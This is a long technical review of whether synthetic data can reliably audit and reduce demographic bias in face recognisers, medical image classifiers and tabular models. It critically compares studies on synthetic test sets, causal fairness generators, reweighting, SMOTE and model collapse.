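| Group | FMR, BFW | FMR, RFW | LR shift, BFW | LR shift, RFW |
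|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

Geradts writes that both collections confirm the direction of the bias, with LRs overstated for Indian and African faces and understated for White faces. This holds for Indian and White faces, but Black faces on BFW had a below-average FMR and no shift in LR. LRs for Asian faces were overstated on BFW and understated on RFW, where they shifted about as much as those for White faces.

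On both real collections, every other group had at least four times the FMR of White faces, as the synthetic test would lead one to expect. But the group that fared worst was Indian faces on BFW and African faces on RFW, so part of the problem is that real test sets have distortions of their own. Both consist of celebrity photographs from the internet, and their makers assigned the group labels. The size of the bias also differs, with a spread in LRs of 0.77 to 1.17 on BFW and only 0.21 to 0.36 on RFW.

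Tests on synthetic and real data disagree most clearly on good photographs. The synthetic passport photographs showed almost no difference between groups, but NIST found gaps of more than 200-fold on government photographs. The near-duplicate filter may be one reason. It compared people by their passport photographs, so it removed the pairs most likely to cause false matches in this part of the test.

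Geradts also tested a possible remedy, which adjusts each score according to how strongly the face resembles the 100 most similar faces in a panel of 600 strangers. On synthetic video, this halved the spread in LRs from 0.75 to 0.37. But on real surveillance images of 130 people, it gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1, which wrongly supports a match. A simpler version that uses the whole panel did this for only 0.5%. With this version, calibrating on synthetic stills worked almost as well for the real images as calibrating on the real images themselves. Those 130 people were mostly Croatian, so this test could not measure differences between groups.

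### Why generators distort some groups more than others

Generators have fewer real examples of rare groups to learn from, and they also depict some groups more often than others when the prompt doesn't specify a group. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* counted whom eight image generators, including Qwen-Image, depict when asked for "a person". In six of them, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Young Black women appeared about a quarter as often as they would if the generators represented everyone equally.

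A tester can correct the number of faces from each group by asking for each group explicitly, as Geradts did. This doesn't make the faces within a group more varied, so 1,000 requests for a West African woman may produce 1,000 versions of a few faces.

Recognisers trained on synthetic faces provide indirect evidence of the same problem. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) collected results for 12 such recognisers and three trained on real faces, all tested on the real photographs in RFW. All 15 did best on White faces. The three trained on real faces did worst on Asian faces, while ten of the 12 trained on synthetic faces did worst on African faces. This suggests that the synthetic sets preserve less of what distinguishes one African face from another.

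### Ranking recognisers instead of groups

Synthetic faces may be good enough for a different purpose, finding out which recogniser is best overall. *Beyond Real Faces* examined three synthetic sets built for testing. The researchers judged that only Syn-Multi-PIE showed potential, because its images of each person varied enough and its different people were distinct enough. They had not yet checked whether testing on it ranked recognisers correctly.

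Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, compared the two by running 24 recognisers on 12 synthetic sets and seven real ones. Two of the synthetic sets built for testing agreed poorly with the real sets. Syn-Multi-PIE's ranking of the recognisers was almost unrelated to the real rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.03, and ControlFace10k tended to reverse the order (−0.52). The best two sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, reached 0.87, although they were designed for training. A synthetic test set can therefore have plausible statistics and still rank recognisers differently from real data.

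Realistic images did not guarantee a good test either. A common measure of realism compares the statistics of two sets of images and gives closer matches lower scores. Sets with very poor scores ranked recognisers badly, but CemiFace had better scores than Vec2Face and was a worse test. For the best two sets, agreement was weakest at the strictest threshold, which allows no false matches. The researchers attribute this to different synthetic people looking unnaturally alike.

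A synthetic test set that ranks recognisers well may still misstate how much their accuracy differs between groups. If the synthetic Black faces were so alike that every recogniser's error rate on them rose by 5 percentage points, the ranking would not change, but each recogniser would appear more biased than it is.

### Small groups in tables of records

Tabular data allow a cleaner test, because researchers can set aside most of a large data set as a reference and treat the rest as all the data they have. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* with five data sets from medicine and finance. In one, on predicting income, they used 8,400 records to train a classifier, 2,100 as the ordinary test set and 19,600 as the reference. They trained CTGAN, a GAN for tables, on the 2,100 test records and used it to generate a large test set for each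 group.

The generator is trained only on the small test set, but it can still improve the estimate because it adds an assumption that the groups have something in common. If education is related to income in a similar way in every group, the generator can learn the relationship from 1,800 White people and apply it to 20 Native Americans. The resulting estimate has less random error because it depends less on which 20 people happen to be in the test set. But if the relationship is different for Native Americans, the estimate will be wrong however many records the generator makes.

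For combinations of two attributes, such as young women or Black men, the average error in the estimated accuracy was 11.9 points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test set. The error of 20.3 points is surprisingly high. The researchers included only combinations with at least 100 records, and with 100 records the standard error is at most 5 points, so something other than a shortage of data must have contributed to the error.

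Results for single groups in the income data show both sides of the trade-off. The estimates from synthetic data were wrong by the following amounts:

| Share of the data | Approximate real test records | Error of the synthetic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1,800 | 0.3 points |
| 9% | 190 | 17.6 points |
| 3% | 60 | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 20 | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 20 | 1.0 points |

For the two smallest groups, the synthetic estimate is much more accurate than a test on 20 real records, which would have a standard error of around 7 points. For the second largest group (presumably Black people), it is far less accurate than a test on the 190 real records, which would give a usable figure with a standard error of at most 3.6 points.

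Of the three generators that van Breugel and colleagues compared, CTGAN scored best on measures of how closely the synthetic records as a whole resembled real ones. With the other two, the errors ranged from 16 to 38 points. But CTGAN's good overall score did not reflect its failure on the second group, so an auditor needs to check the quality of synthetic data for each group separately.

Van Breugel and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by training several generators from different random starting points and measuring how much the results vary. Across the five data sets, the resulting intervals contained the true value more often than the usual intervals from the real test set. For groups with fewer than ten records, the intervals were so wide that the researchers recommend collecting more data. This method can miss some errors, though, because generators of the same type trained on the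 same records can all make the same mistake.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, applied the idea to intensive-care records. They divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In 72% to 84% of the groups, a large synthetic test set came closer to the reference result than a small real one did. However, they had trained the generator on all of a group's patients, including those used for the reference result, while the small real test set contained only a fifth of the group. A hospital with only the small set could not build such a generator.

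### An audit with synthetic chest scans

The same problem affects most of the evidence in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), which reports unusually close agreement between synthetic and real tests. The researchers used 168,694 slices from chest CT scans of 1,718 patients, some with COVID-19 and some healthy. They divided the patients into ten groups by sex and five age ranges.

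Their generator is a version of Stable Diffusion that they trained further on 62,829 of the slices. A short text gives the patient's age and sex and whether the scan should show COVID-19. They used the generator both to retrain classifiers and to audit one. For the audit, they ran a classifier trained on real scans on three sets of images:

- a reference set of 71,037 real slices from 746 patients
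- a small real set of 16,761 slices from 187 patients, like one that a hospital might have
- a synthetic set of 71,037 slices with the same mix of age, sex and disease as the reference set.

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is more informative than accuracy when one answer is rare. From the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

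MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a useless one has an MCC of 0. Suppose 50 of 1,000 slices show disease. A classifier that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. One that finds 40 of the 50 diseased slices and wrongly flags 40 healthy ones is also right 95% of the time, but its MCC is 0.61.

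Ibrahim and colleagues could rank seven of the ten groups. These groups ranked in the same order on the synthetic set as on the reference set, both by MCC and by recall (the true positive rate), giving a rank correlation of 1.00. On the small real set, the correlation was 0.61 for MCC and 0.68 for recall. A random ordering of seven groups would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of matching perfectly. On a third measure, which summarises the trade-off between finding disease and raising false alarms, the synthetic set's rank correlation was only 0.43.

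The scores agreed less well than the order did. The table shows the average difference from the reference MCC, by how many slices of the group were in the small real set.

| Slices in the small real set | Synthetic set | Small real set |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.081 | 0.183 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.178 | 0.070 |

This crossover matches the arithmetic, but the 1,500 slices come from only about 17 patients, at about 90 slices per patient, and slices from the same patient look much alike. The groups of women under 20 and women over 80 each had fewer than 200 slices, the equivalent of about two patients. It isn't surprising that a synthetic set gave a better estimate than real data from so few patients.

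A more serious weakness is that the researchers trained the generator mostly on slices from the reference set. According to the paper's slice counts, they trained it on 62,829 slices, all of which are in either the reference set or the small set. The small set has only 16,761 slices, so at least 46,068 of the training slices must be in the reference set, where they make up at least 65% of the total. The synthetic set therefore consisted largely of variations on the reference patients, while the small real set came from different patients. The comparison favours the synthetic set and does not show how well it would predict results on patients the generator has never seen. A fairer test would train the generator on the small set alone, as van Breugel and colleagues did.

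A second weakness is that the generator may not depict age reliably. A separate classifier identified the intended age range of synthetic scans, out of five possible ranges, only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For sex, accuracy was about 85%. The age classifier may have caused some of the errors, since age is probably hard to see in a single slice. But if many of the scans labelled "over 80" look like those of younger patients, we can't learn much about patients over 80 from the synthetic set.

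The perfect ranking by MCC may arise partly because MCC depends on how common the disease is, and the researchers gave the synthetic set the same share of diseased slices in each group as the reference set. A classifier that is right about 98% of diseased slices and 98% of healthy ones has an MCC of 0.96 if half of the slices show disease, but 0.69 if 2% do. Groups with different shares of disease would therefore rank in a similar order on both sets even if the generator ignored age. This can't explain the perfect ranking by recall, because recall does not depend on how common the disease is.

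The distortion also affects the overall results. The classifier was 99.6% accurate on the small real set and 98.7% accurate on a synthetic set of the same size, so it made more than three times as many errors on the synthetic set. When the researchers chose a threshold on separate real scans instead of using the default, the difference in MCC between real and synthetic scans shrank by about 45%. They advise against tuning the threshold on the synthetic scans because that would hide the distortion.

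### Better real test sets

Real test sets for bias have improved too. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) at Sony AI introduced FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects agreed to this use, were paid and can withdraw their pictures at any time. They described their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. About 45% of the images come from Africa, while most other collections have very few from there.

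The groups in FHIBE are still small when people are divided by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images in each of the 1,234 groups. If the true error rate is 10%, an estimate from nine images has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a heavily distorted synthetic test could be more accurate for a group of that size. A collection like this is more useful for measuring δ in broad groups, such as all women or all people with dark skin, than for testing the smallest groups directly.

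### Combining real and synthetic tests

An auditor can combine the two kinds of data. If the real estimate has a standard error of s and the synthetic one has a distortion of about δ, the most accurate weighted average gives the real estimate a weight of δ²/(δ² + s²). For the hospital with 40 X-rays, s is 4.7 points. If δ is 3 points, the real estimate gets a weight of 29%, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 2.5 points, which is smaller than that of either test alone. Van Breugel and colleagues found that adding the real test records to the synthetic ones almost always helped.

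The calculation requires a value for δ, and statisticians have proposed two ways to deal with this. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of real examples with correct labels to estimate and remove the bias in a large set with machine-made labels. This works when the hospital has thousands of real X-rays of women over 80 but expert diagnoses for only 40 of them. If, for 95% of the X-rays, the machine-made labels correctly show whether the classifier was right, the standard error falls from 4.7 points to about 3.5.

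The method does not help in the same way if the X-rays themselves are synthetic, because they don't correspond to any of the 40 real ones. Correcting the synthetic error rate by the difference between the synthetic and real rates gives back the real rate, with all its uncertainty. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead estimates the gap between real and synthetic data from other, similar tasks. In an audit for bias, this could mean using the gap in well-represented groups to estimate the gap for women over 80. That is only justified if the generator depicts these women about as well as it depicts everybody else. Geradts's near-duplicates and van Breugel's second group show that an auditor cannot assume this.

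## What retraining on synthetic data can and cannot add

Developers can add synthetic examples to the training data to narrow a disparity. How well this works depends on whether the disparity comes from a shortage of examples, a correlation between group and label, or wrong labels.

### What synthetic examples do to each cause

Suppose a hospital's archive has 9,800 X-rays of men and 200 of women. If the developers add 9,600 synthetic X-rays of women, women make up half of the training examples, so the classifier can no longer reach a low training error while doing badly on them. The classifier may also see more varied women, if the generator produces any that differ in useful ways from the 200 real ones. The developers could give women the same weight without a generator by counting each real X-ray of a woman 49 times, but they would need new images to add variety. *Synthetic Data Augmentation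 for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that with a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding synthetic examples is equivalent to reweighting the real ones.

Synthetic examples can also break a correlation between group and label. Suppose another archive has images of 1,000 men, 700 of them sick, and 1,000 women, 300 of them sick. A classifier could reach 70% accuracy from signs of sex alone. Adding 400 synthetic images of healthy men and 400 of sick women brings each combination of sex and diagnosis to 700 images, so sex no longer predicts disease.

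But this creates a new shortcut. Every synthetic woman is sick and every synthetic man is healthy, so a classifier that can detect both sex and traces of the generator can label all 800 synthetic images correctly without using signs of disease. Learning this shortcut doesn't help it diagnose real patients. The developers could prevent this by keeping only 300 real images of each combination of sex and diagnosis and adding the same number of synthetic images to each, but they would have to discard 800 real images.

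Wrong labels are harder to fix, because a generator learns them too. Suppose group B has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified, but managers recorded 300 of the qualified ones as unqualified. Among applicants who look qualified, only 40% have the label "qualified", so a classifier with a 50% threshold rejects them all. The table shows the effect of adding synthetic applicants from a generator trained on these records.

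| Synthetic applicants added | Whom the managers mislabelled | Qualified-looking applicants with the right label | Classifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A random 300 | 200 of 500 (40%) | Reject |
| 10,000, with labels in the recorded proportions | A random 300 | 2,200 of 5,500 (40%) | Reject |
| 600, all with the label "qualified" | A random 300 | 800 of 1,100 (73%) | Accept |
| 600, all with the label "qualified" | All 300 who had a career break | 0 of 300 with a career break | Reject those with a career break |

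Simply generating more applicants reproduces the managers' errors in the same proportion. Generating 600 qualified ones works if the errors are random, but only because the developers assumed that half of group B is qualified. If the records were right, training on the same 600 would make the classifier accept 300 unqualified people. The generator adds nothing here, since counting each of the 200 positive records four times also gives 800 positive records out of 1,100. If the managers rejected everyone with a career break, the generator's training data contains no group B applicant with a career break who is labelled as qualified, so it is unlikely to produce any.

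### The information argument

These examples illustrate a general limit. Let X stand for the facts a classifier needs, such as how a disease looks in women over 80. Let D be the real training data and Z the trained classifier. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If the generator has learned only from D, then the synthetic data and the classifier are both the result of computations on D and some random numbers. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

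I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

No amount of generating can therefore give the classifier more information about these women than the real data contains. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this argument to explain why language models deteriorate when they train on their own output. They also show how synthetic data can escape the limit. If a signal S from outside influences the process, the bound becomes

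I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information about X that S provides beyond D. In work on bias, S can be the photographs used to pretrain the generator, the judgments of people who label or discard its images, or the assumptions of its designers. The assumption that half of group B is qualified was a signal of this kind.

Suppose an archive contains 40 real X-rays of women over 80, none of which shows a certain type of pneumonia. A generator trained only on that archive may combine the appearance of this pneumonia in younger women with signs of old age. The resulting images may be accurate, but nothing in the archive can confirm that the disease looks the same in both age groups.

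### Why generated examples may help anyway

The inequality limits what a classifier could learn from the real data, but classifiers usually learn less than that. A neural network trained on 200 X-rays of women can memorise them instead of learning features that apply to other women. A generator can act as a regulariser by spreading the 200 examples into a smoother range of plausible ones. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias. As in tests on synthetic data, the generator's systematic errors remain however many samples it produces, so the benefit levels off.

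Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, tested how much synthetic images help a classifier when the generator learns only from the classifier's own training set. They used four types of generator, four types of classifier and six image collections, two of them medical. They added as many as eight synthetic images per real one, and the classifier's accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The images tended to help most when they were hard to distinguish from real ones and the classifier had room to improve. If a classifier gets 12% of images wrong and the best possible classifier of its type would get 9% wrong, no training data can raise its accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

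Flipping, cropping and slightly rotating the real images also achieved most of the largest gains, without a generator. Kua and Song gave both methods the same number of training steps. This matters because their classifiers trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so eight synthetic images per real one meant nine times as many steps. In older experiments with GANs, *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) found no obvious gain from adding synthetic images to these standard methods, and sometimes a loss.

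Both results concern overall accuracy, which could hide a gain for a small group. Kua and Song also trained each generator only once per training set, so their error bars don't include the variation between generator training runs.

A generator pretrained on outside data can contribute new information, but the outside data itself may be more useful. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared training a classifier on a generator's synthetic images with training it on relevant real photographs, found by searching the huge collection the generator had learned from. Training on the real photographs worked significantly better. The researchers attribute the difference to synthetic images that had visual flaws or didn't show what they were meant to show.

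They did not compare groups of people. If a group is rare in the collection, a search would find few photographs of it, but the generator would also have had few to learn from. A generator is more useful when its makers can share it but cannot share the photographs, as with many hospital archives.

### Generators that repair tables of people

Designers' assumptions play the largest part in generators built to remove bias from tables. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, start with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each column of the table to the columns it influences. A simple graph for income might have these arrows:

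- sex → occupation
- sex → income
- occupation → income
- age → income

DECAF is a GAN with a separate small network for each column. Each network receives only random noise and the columns with arrows pointing to its own column. DECAF fills in each row in the order of the arrows, so sex and age come first, then occupation, then income.

The repair happens after training. To cut the arrow from sex to income, the program gives the income network a randomly drawn sex instead of the one in the row. The row itself keeps its original sex and occupation. Because cutting requires no retraining, one generator can produce tables that meet different definitions of fairness:

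- **Fairness through unawareness** requires that sex has no direct influence on the prediction, so the program cuts the arrow from sex to income.
- **Demographic parity** also requires cutting the arrow from occupation to income, because occupation depends on sex. In the example, only age still influences income.
- **Conditional fairness** allows differences that arise through factors the designer considers legitimate. If occupation is one of them, its arrow stays.

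Scrambling the sex column would be simpler but, like blinding, it would still let the classifier use occupation, which is correlated with sex among real people. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore define a synthetic table as fair if the best classifier trained on it treats real people fairly.

DECAF was tested on Adult, a table of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how much the prediction changes if only the person's sex changes. FairGAN is an earlier method for generating fair tables.

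| Training data | AUC | Gap between men and women (points) | Effect of switching sex (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.807 | 18.0 | 11.6 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 9.7 | 0.9 |

Conditional fairness removed about 80% of the gap with little loss in performance. Demographic parity removed almost all of the gap, but the classifier lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

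Van Breugel and colleagues also inserted bias into a table of credit applications by denying credit to some members of one ethnic group. With no arrows cut, DECAF reproduced the denials, and classifiers trained on its output predicted the original decisions less well as the inserted bias grew. Cutting the arrow from ethnicity to approval removed the bias and improved the predictions.

Removing the influence of ethnicity on the generated decisions may only spread the errors across groups. Suppose one ethnic group makes up a fifth of applicants, and half of its creditworthy members have a wrong denial in the records, while other groups have none. If the program draws ethnicity at random when it generates the decision, about a tenth of creditworthy applicants in every group get a wrong denial. The program can instead enter a favoured group's ethnicity for everyone, which removes the wrong denials.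 But the designer then has to know which group's recorded decisions are correct and, as with the simulated populations, can't learn this from the table alone.

### What the cuts cost in later tests

In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied the same three definitions to ten generators, including DECAF. They used the Adult table and COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants that records who reoffended within two years. They trained classifiers on the synthetic tables and tested them on records of real people.

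Some of DECAF's results did not hold in Golob and colleagues' tests. In the original experiment, cutting the direct arrow from sex to income removed almost three quarters of the gap. In the later tests on Adult, the unawareness cuts removed only 12% of the gap for the GANs and almost none for the causal diffusion models. The two results are not directly comparable, because Golob and colleagues drew their own causal graph and in some tests protected race and country of origin as well as sex. The difference still suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the graph.

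Demographic parity also reduced predictive performance more. With the two most accurate types of generator, the AUC on Adult fell from 0.846 to 0.489 and from 0.805 to 0.493, so the classifiers were no better than guessing. A classifier that guesses usually treats groups alike.

In a larger study of 11 data sets, Golob and colleagues measured how much of the improvement was of this kind. They left the arrows in place and scrambled labels in the synthetic table until the classifier had lost as much AUC as it would have lost from the cuts. For those two types of generator, scrambling produced 96% to 98% of the gap reduction that the demographic parity cuts did, and 75% to 82% of the reduction that the conditional fairness cuts did. Most of the apparent gain in fairness could therefore come from making the classifier worse.

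They also compared the cuts with standard repairs, using synthetic tabular data with a privacy guarantee. The table shows the gap, in points, at the looser of two privacy settings.

| Repair | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 19.0 |
| Reweighing the synthetic table | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Demographic parity cuts in the generator | 0.6 | 14.8 |
| Adjusting predictions to equalised odds | 1.5 | 2.3 |

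Adjusting the predictions after training worked well on both tables, but the cuts worked well only on Adult. Every classifier in this comparison was at best about a percentage point more accurate than one that gives everybody the most common answer, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers worth using. One practical advantage of the cuts is that an agency that publishes a repaired table doesn't have to rely on its users to adjust their predictions.

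### Reweighting and resampling as the alternative

Reweighting real examples requires neither a generator nor a causal graph. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared simple ways of doing this with specialised training methods. One task was to recognise blond hair in 162,770 celebrity photographs, including 22,880 of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men. Subsampling reduces every combination of hair colour and sex to 1,387 photographs, leaving 5,548 in total.

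Discarding 97% of the photographs improved the worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination that the classifier handles worst, from 79.7% to 85.6%. Averaged over this and three other tasks, worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Group DRO is a specialised method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the most errors. Its lead comes from one task, which is about the logical relation between sentences. Each pass through the data took almost eight times as long as with subsampling.

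Subsampling may work so well partly because the networks had already trained on large general datasets and needed few examples of the new task. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for data in which extreme values are common.

Generators therefore have to beat these methods, not just ordinary training. Ma and colleagues made that comparison in a simulation with two groups. They also tested SMOTE, a much simpler way to create synthetic examples. SMOTE picks a real example, finds a similar one with the same group and label, and creates a new one at a random point between them. From a 30-year-old applicant earning $20,000 and a 40-year-old earning $30,000, it might create a 35-year-old earning $25,000.

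The table shows averages over 200 runs. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between the groups. "Equal sizes" means all four combinations of group and label carried the same weight. "Tuned sizes" means a search on held-out examples chose how much to add to each combination, allowing accuracy to fall at most one point below its level without balancing.

| Method | Gap, equal sizes | Accuracy, equal sizes | Gap, tuned sizes | Accuracy, tuned sizes |
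|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 28.0 | 61.9% | – | – |
| Reweighting | 23.6 | 73.5% | 16.7 | 73.1% |
| SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6% | 14.5 | 75.3% |

SMOTE beat reweighting by about 2 points, so the synthetic examples helped, but tuning the amounts reduced the gap by about 7 points with either method. A study that tunes the amount of synthetic data but not the weights in its baseline could therefore attribute the effect of tuning to the generator. Making the combinations equal in size left most of the gap in place, because it changes how many people each combination contains but not how those people differ.

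On the real COMPAS records, SMOTE again left a smaller gap between men and women than reweighting did. A diffusion model did about as well as SMOTE when the search limited the loss of accuracy, and left the smallest gap when the search limited the loss of MCC instead. Balancing to equal sizes sometimes gave worse predictions than no balancing. In the simulations, results became unstable when the smallest combinations had only a few dozen examples, which is when developers most want synthetic data.

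### Training repeatedly on model output

The generators discussed so far learned from real data, but the output of one model often ends up in the training data of the next, for example when developers collect images from the internet. As this repeats, rare features disappear first. A feature that occurs in 1% of examples is missing from about 37% of random samples of 100. If a generator trains on a sample without that feature, later generators can't recover it from that generator's output. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

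In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) measured how different groups fare when models train on the outputs of earlier models. In one set-up, a single generator supplied all the images, and each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. In the other, each generator also trained on the previous generator's images. They used two datasets of digit images, with colour standing in for a demographic group, and two of faces.

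In the chains of classifiers, accuracy on both digit collections fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder one, photographs of house numbers, the gaps in positive predictions and in error rates each grew by about 20 points. When the generators also formed a chain, their images became useless for training after about 15 generations for simple handwritten digits, 5 for house numbers and between 1 and 5 for faces. In the celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared.

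Collapse did not always favour the larger group. The handwritten digits converged on a shape like an 8, which happened to be in the category the researchers had designated as beneficial. This convergence hardly changed the balance between the colours.

The face experiments are weaker evidence about repeated training because the generators were poor from the start. In the first generation, classifiers for the celebrity photographs performed close to chance, and those for the other face collection scored 57% on a question with two possible answers.

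Developers could easily miss the decline. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier on labels produced by the previous classifier, accuracy was almost 100% and the gap in error rates was close to zero. They could see the problem only when they scored the classifiers on the original real data.

How fast bias grows also depends on how a model chooses its outputs. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a data set are women. A model that labels nurses as women 70% of the time preserves that share, but one that always gives the likelier answer raises it to 100%, and the next model is trained on those labels. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that the amount of amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

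Wyllie and colleagues propose a corrective sampling method called STAR. For each small batch of training examples, it draws a pool 25% to 33% larger than the batch, uses classifiers to estimate each example's group and label, and selects the same number from each combination of group and label where possible. If a combination runs out, STAR fills the remaining places at random. For a batch of 100 and a pool of 125, the target for four combinations is 25 each. If one combination makes up 5% of the pool, the pool contains only about six examples of it, about 19 short of the target.

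In the chains of classifiers, STAR reduced the gaps between groups in positive predictions and error rates on three of the four datasets. It did not help on the face dataset with seven racial groups, because the original generator produced too few usable faces of people who weren't White. When the generators also formed a chain, using STAR to train them preserved the balance of groups better than using it to train the classifiers, but sometimes lowered accuracy. Selecting rare examples more often also exposes them to more rounds of copying, which may make them deteriorate faster.

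Wyllie and colleagues describe training only on the latest model's output as a worst case. When half the training data was real, the decline was much slower. Li and colleagues likewise say collapse is strongest when synthetic data gradually replaces real data. Adding synthetic examples once to a real training set carries much less risk, unless the generator was trained on images from other generators.

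### Controls for a convincing experiment

To show that synthetic data reduced a disparity, an experiment needs several controls:

- **A real test set.** It should contain people whom neither the classifier nor the generator has seen. Developers also need real examples with group labels to choose between versions of a classifier. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.
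- **A resampling baseline.** The experiment should include reweighting, subsampling and ordinary image augmentation, with as much tuning as the synthetic method gets. If synthetic data beats only the unbalanced training set, the extra weight on small groups may explain the whole gain.
- **Equal compute.** Every classifier should train for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a classifier with more synthetic data may do better simply because it has trained for longer.
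- **All real data counted.** If the generator learned from 60,000 real scans and the classifier has only 5,000, the baseline classifier should get all 60,000. For a pretrained generator, a fair comparison would add relevant real images from its training collection, or at least a classifier pretrained on similar data.
- **Results for each group.** A smaller gap can be a case of levelling down, in which the better-served groups get worse results and nobody gains. Researchers should report each group's error rates before and after retraining, over several training runs of both the generator and the classifier. If accuracy falls, scrambling labels until a comparison classifier loses as much accuracy shows how much of the smaller gap comes from worse predictions.

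## Retraining experiments with faces

In 2018, Daniel McDuff, Roger Cheng and Ashish Kapoor used rendered heads to find the failures of commercial face detectors, but they left open whether such images could also correct a classifier. A year later, McDuff and colleagues tried this with images from a GAN instead of a renderer. They trained three classifiers of the same design to tell men from women and tested them on a separate set of images.

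| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14,000 real photographs (5,000 White, 5,000 Northeast Asian, 3,000 South Asian, 1,000 Black) | 81% |
| The same, plus 800 generated faces that the search had found to cause errors | 87% |
| Their balanced collection of real photographs | 92% |

The 800 faces helped, but the paper does not report accuracy by group. If the test set contained the four groups in equal numbers, an overall gain of 6 percentage points could mean 6 points for every group, which would leave the gaps between them unchanged, or 24 points for one group and none for the others.

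The generator had learned from more data than a developer with an unbalanced collection would have. It was trained on the balanced collection, which has 5,000 photographs of each group, while the unbalanced classifier was trained on only 1,000 photographs of Black people. The 800 synthetic faces therefore added outside information, which is how synthetic data can get past the limit set by the information argument. A developer who had the 5,000 photographs could train the classifier on them directly, which gave the best result of the three.

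McDuff and colleagues did not try adding 800 randomly generated faces, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search for failures mattered. Choosing faces that the classifier appears to get wrong also raises the share of mislabeled faces among those added. The gender of 1.75% of generated faces didn't match their label. If the classifier was right about 81% of generated faces too, these mislabeled faces would make up about 7% of its apparent failures, and retraining would reinforce the wrong labels.

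### Pretraining on rendered heads

Rendered images can supply information that a collection of photographs lacks, such as what a face looks like from every angle. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2019) tested whether a face recogniser could learn this from rendered data and retain it. They used a statistical model of the head's shape and colour, built from 200 three-dimensional scans, to render a million images of 20,000 imaginary people. They turned the heads up to 90° to either side, with all angles equally common.

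The researchers pretrained a recogniser on these images and then fine-tuned it on CASIA-WebFace, which has about 456,000 web photographs of 10,575 people. The table gives percentage accuracy for Multi-PIE, a set of studio photographs, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). For IJB-A, which has more difficult poses and lighting, it gives the share of matching pairs that the recogniser accepts at a false match rate (FMR) of 10%.

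| Training data | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 88.9 | 80.1 | 62.5 |
| A quarter of the real photographs | 83.6 | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| Rendered, then a quarter of the real photographs | 91.3 | 93.6 | 85.0 |
| All real photographs | 91.2 | 94.1 | 86.8 |
| Rendered, then all real photographs | 93.3 | 95.8 | 90.6 |

Pretraining improved results on all three tests. With it, training on a quarter of the real photographs worked almost as well as training on all of them, although results on LFW and IJB-A were slightly worse.

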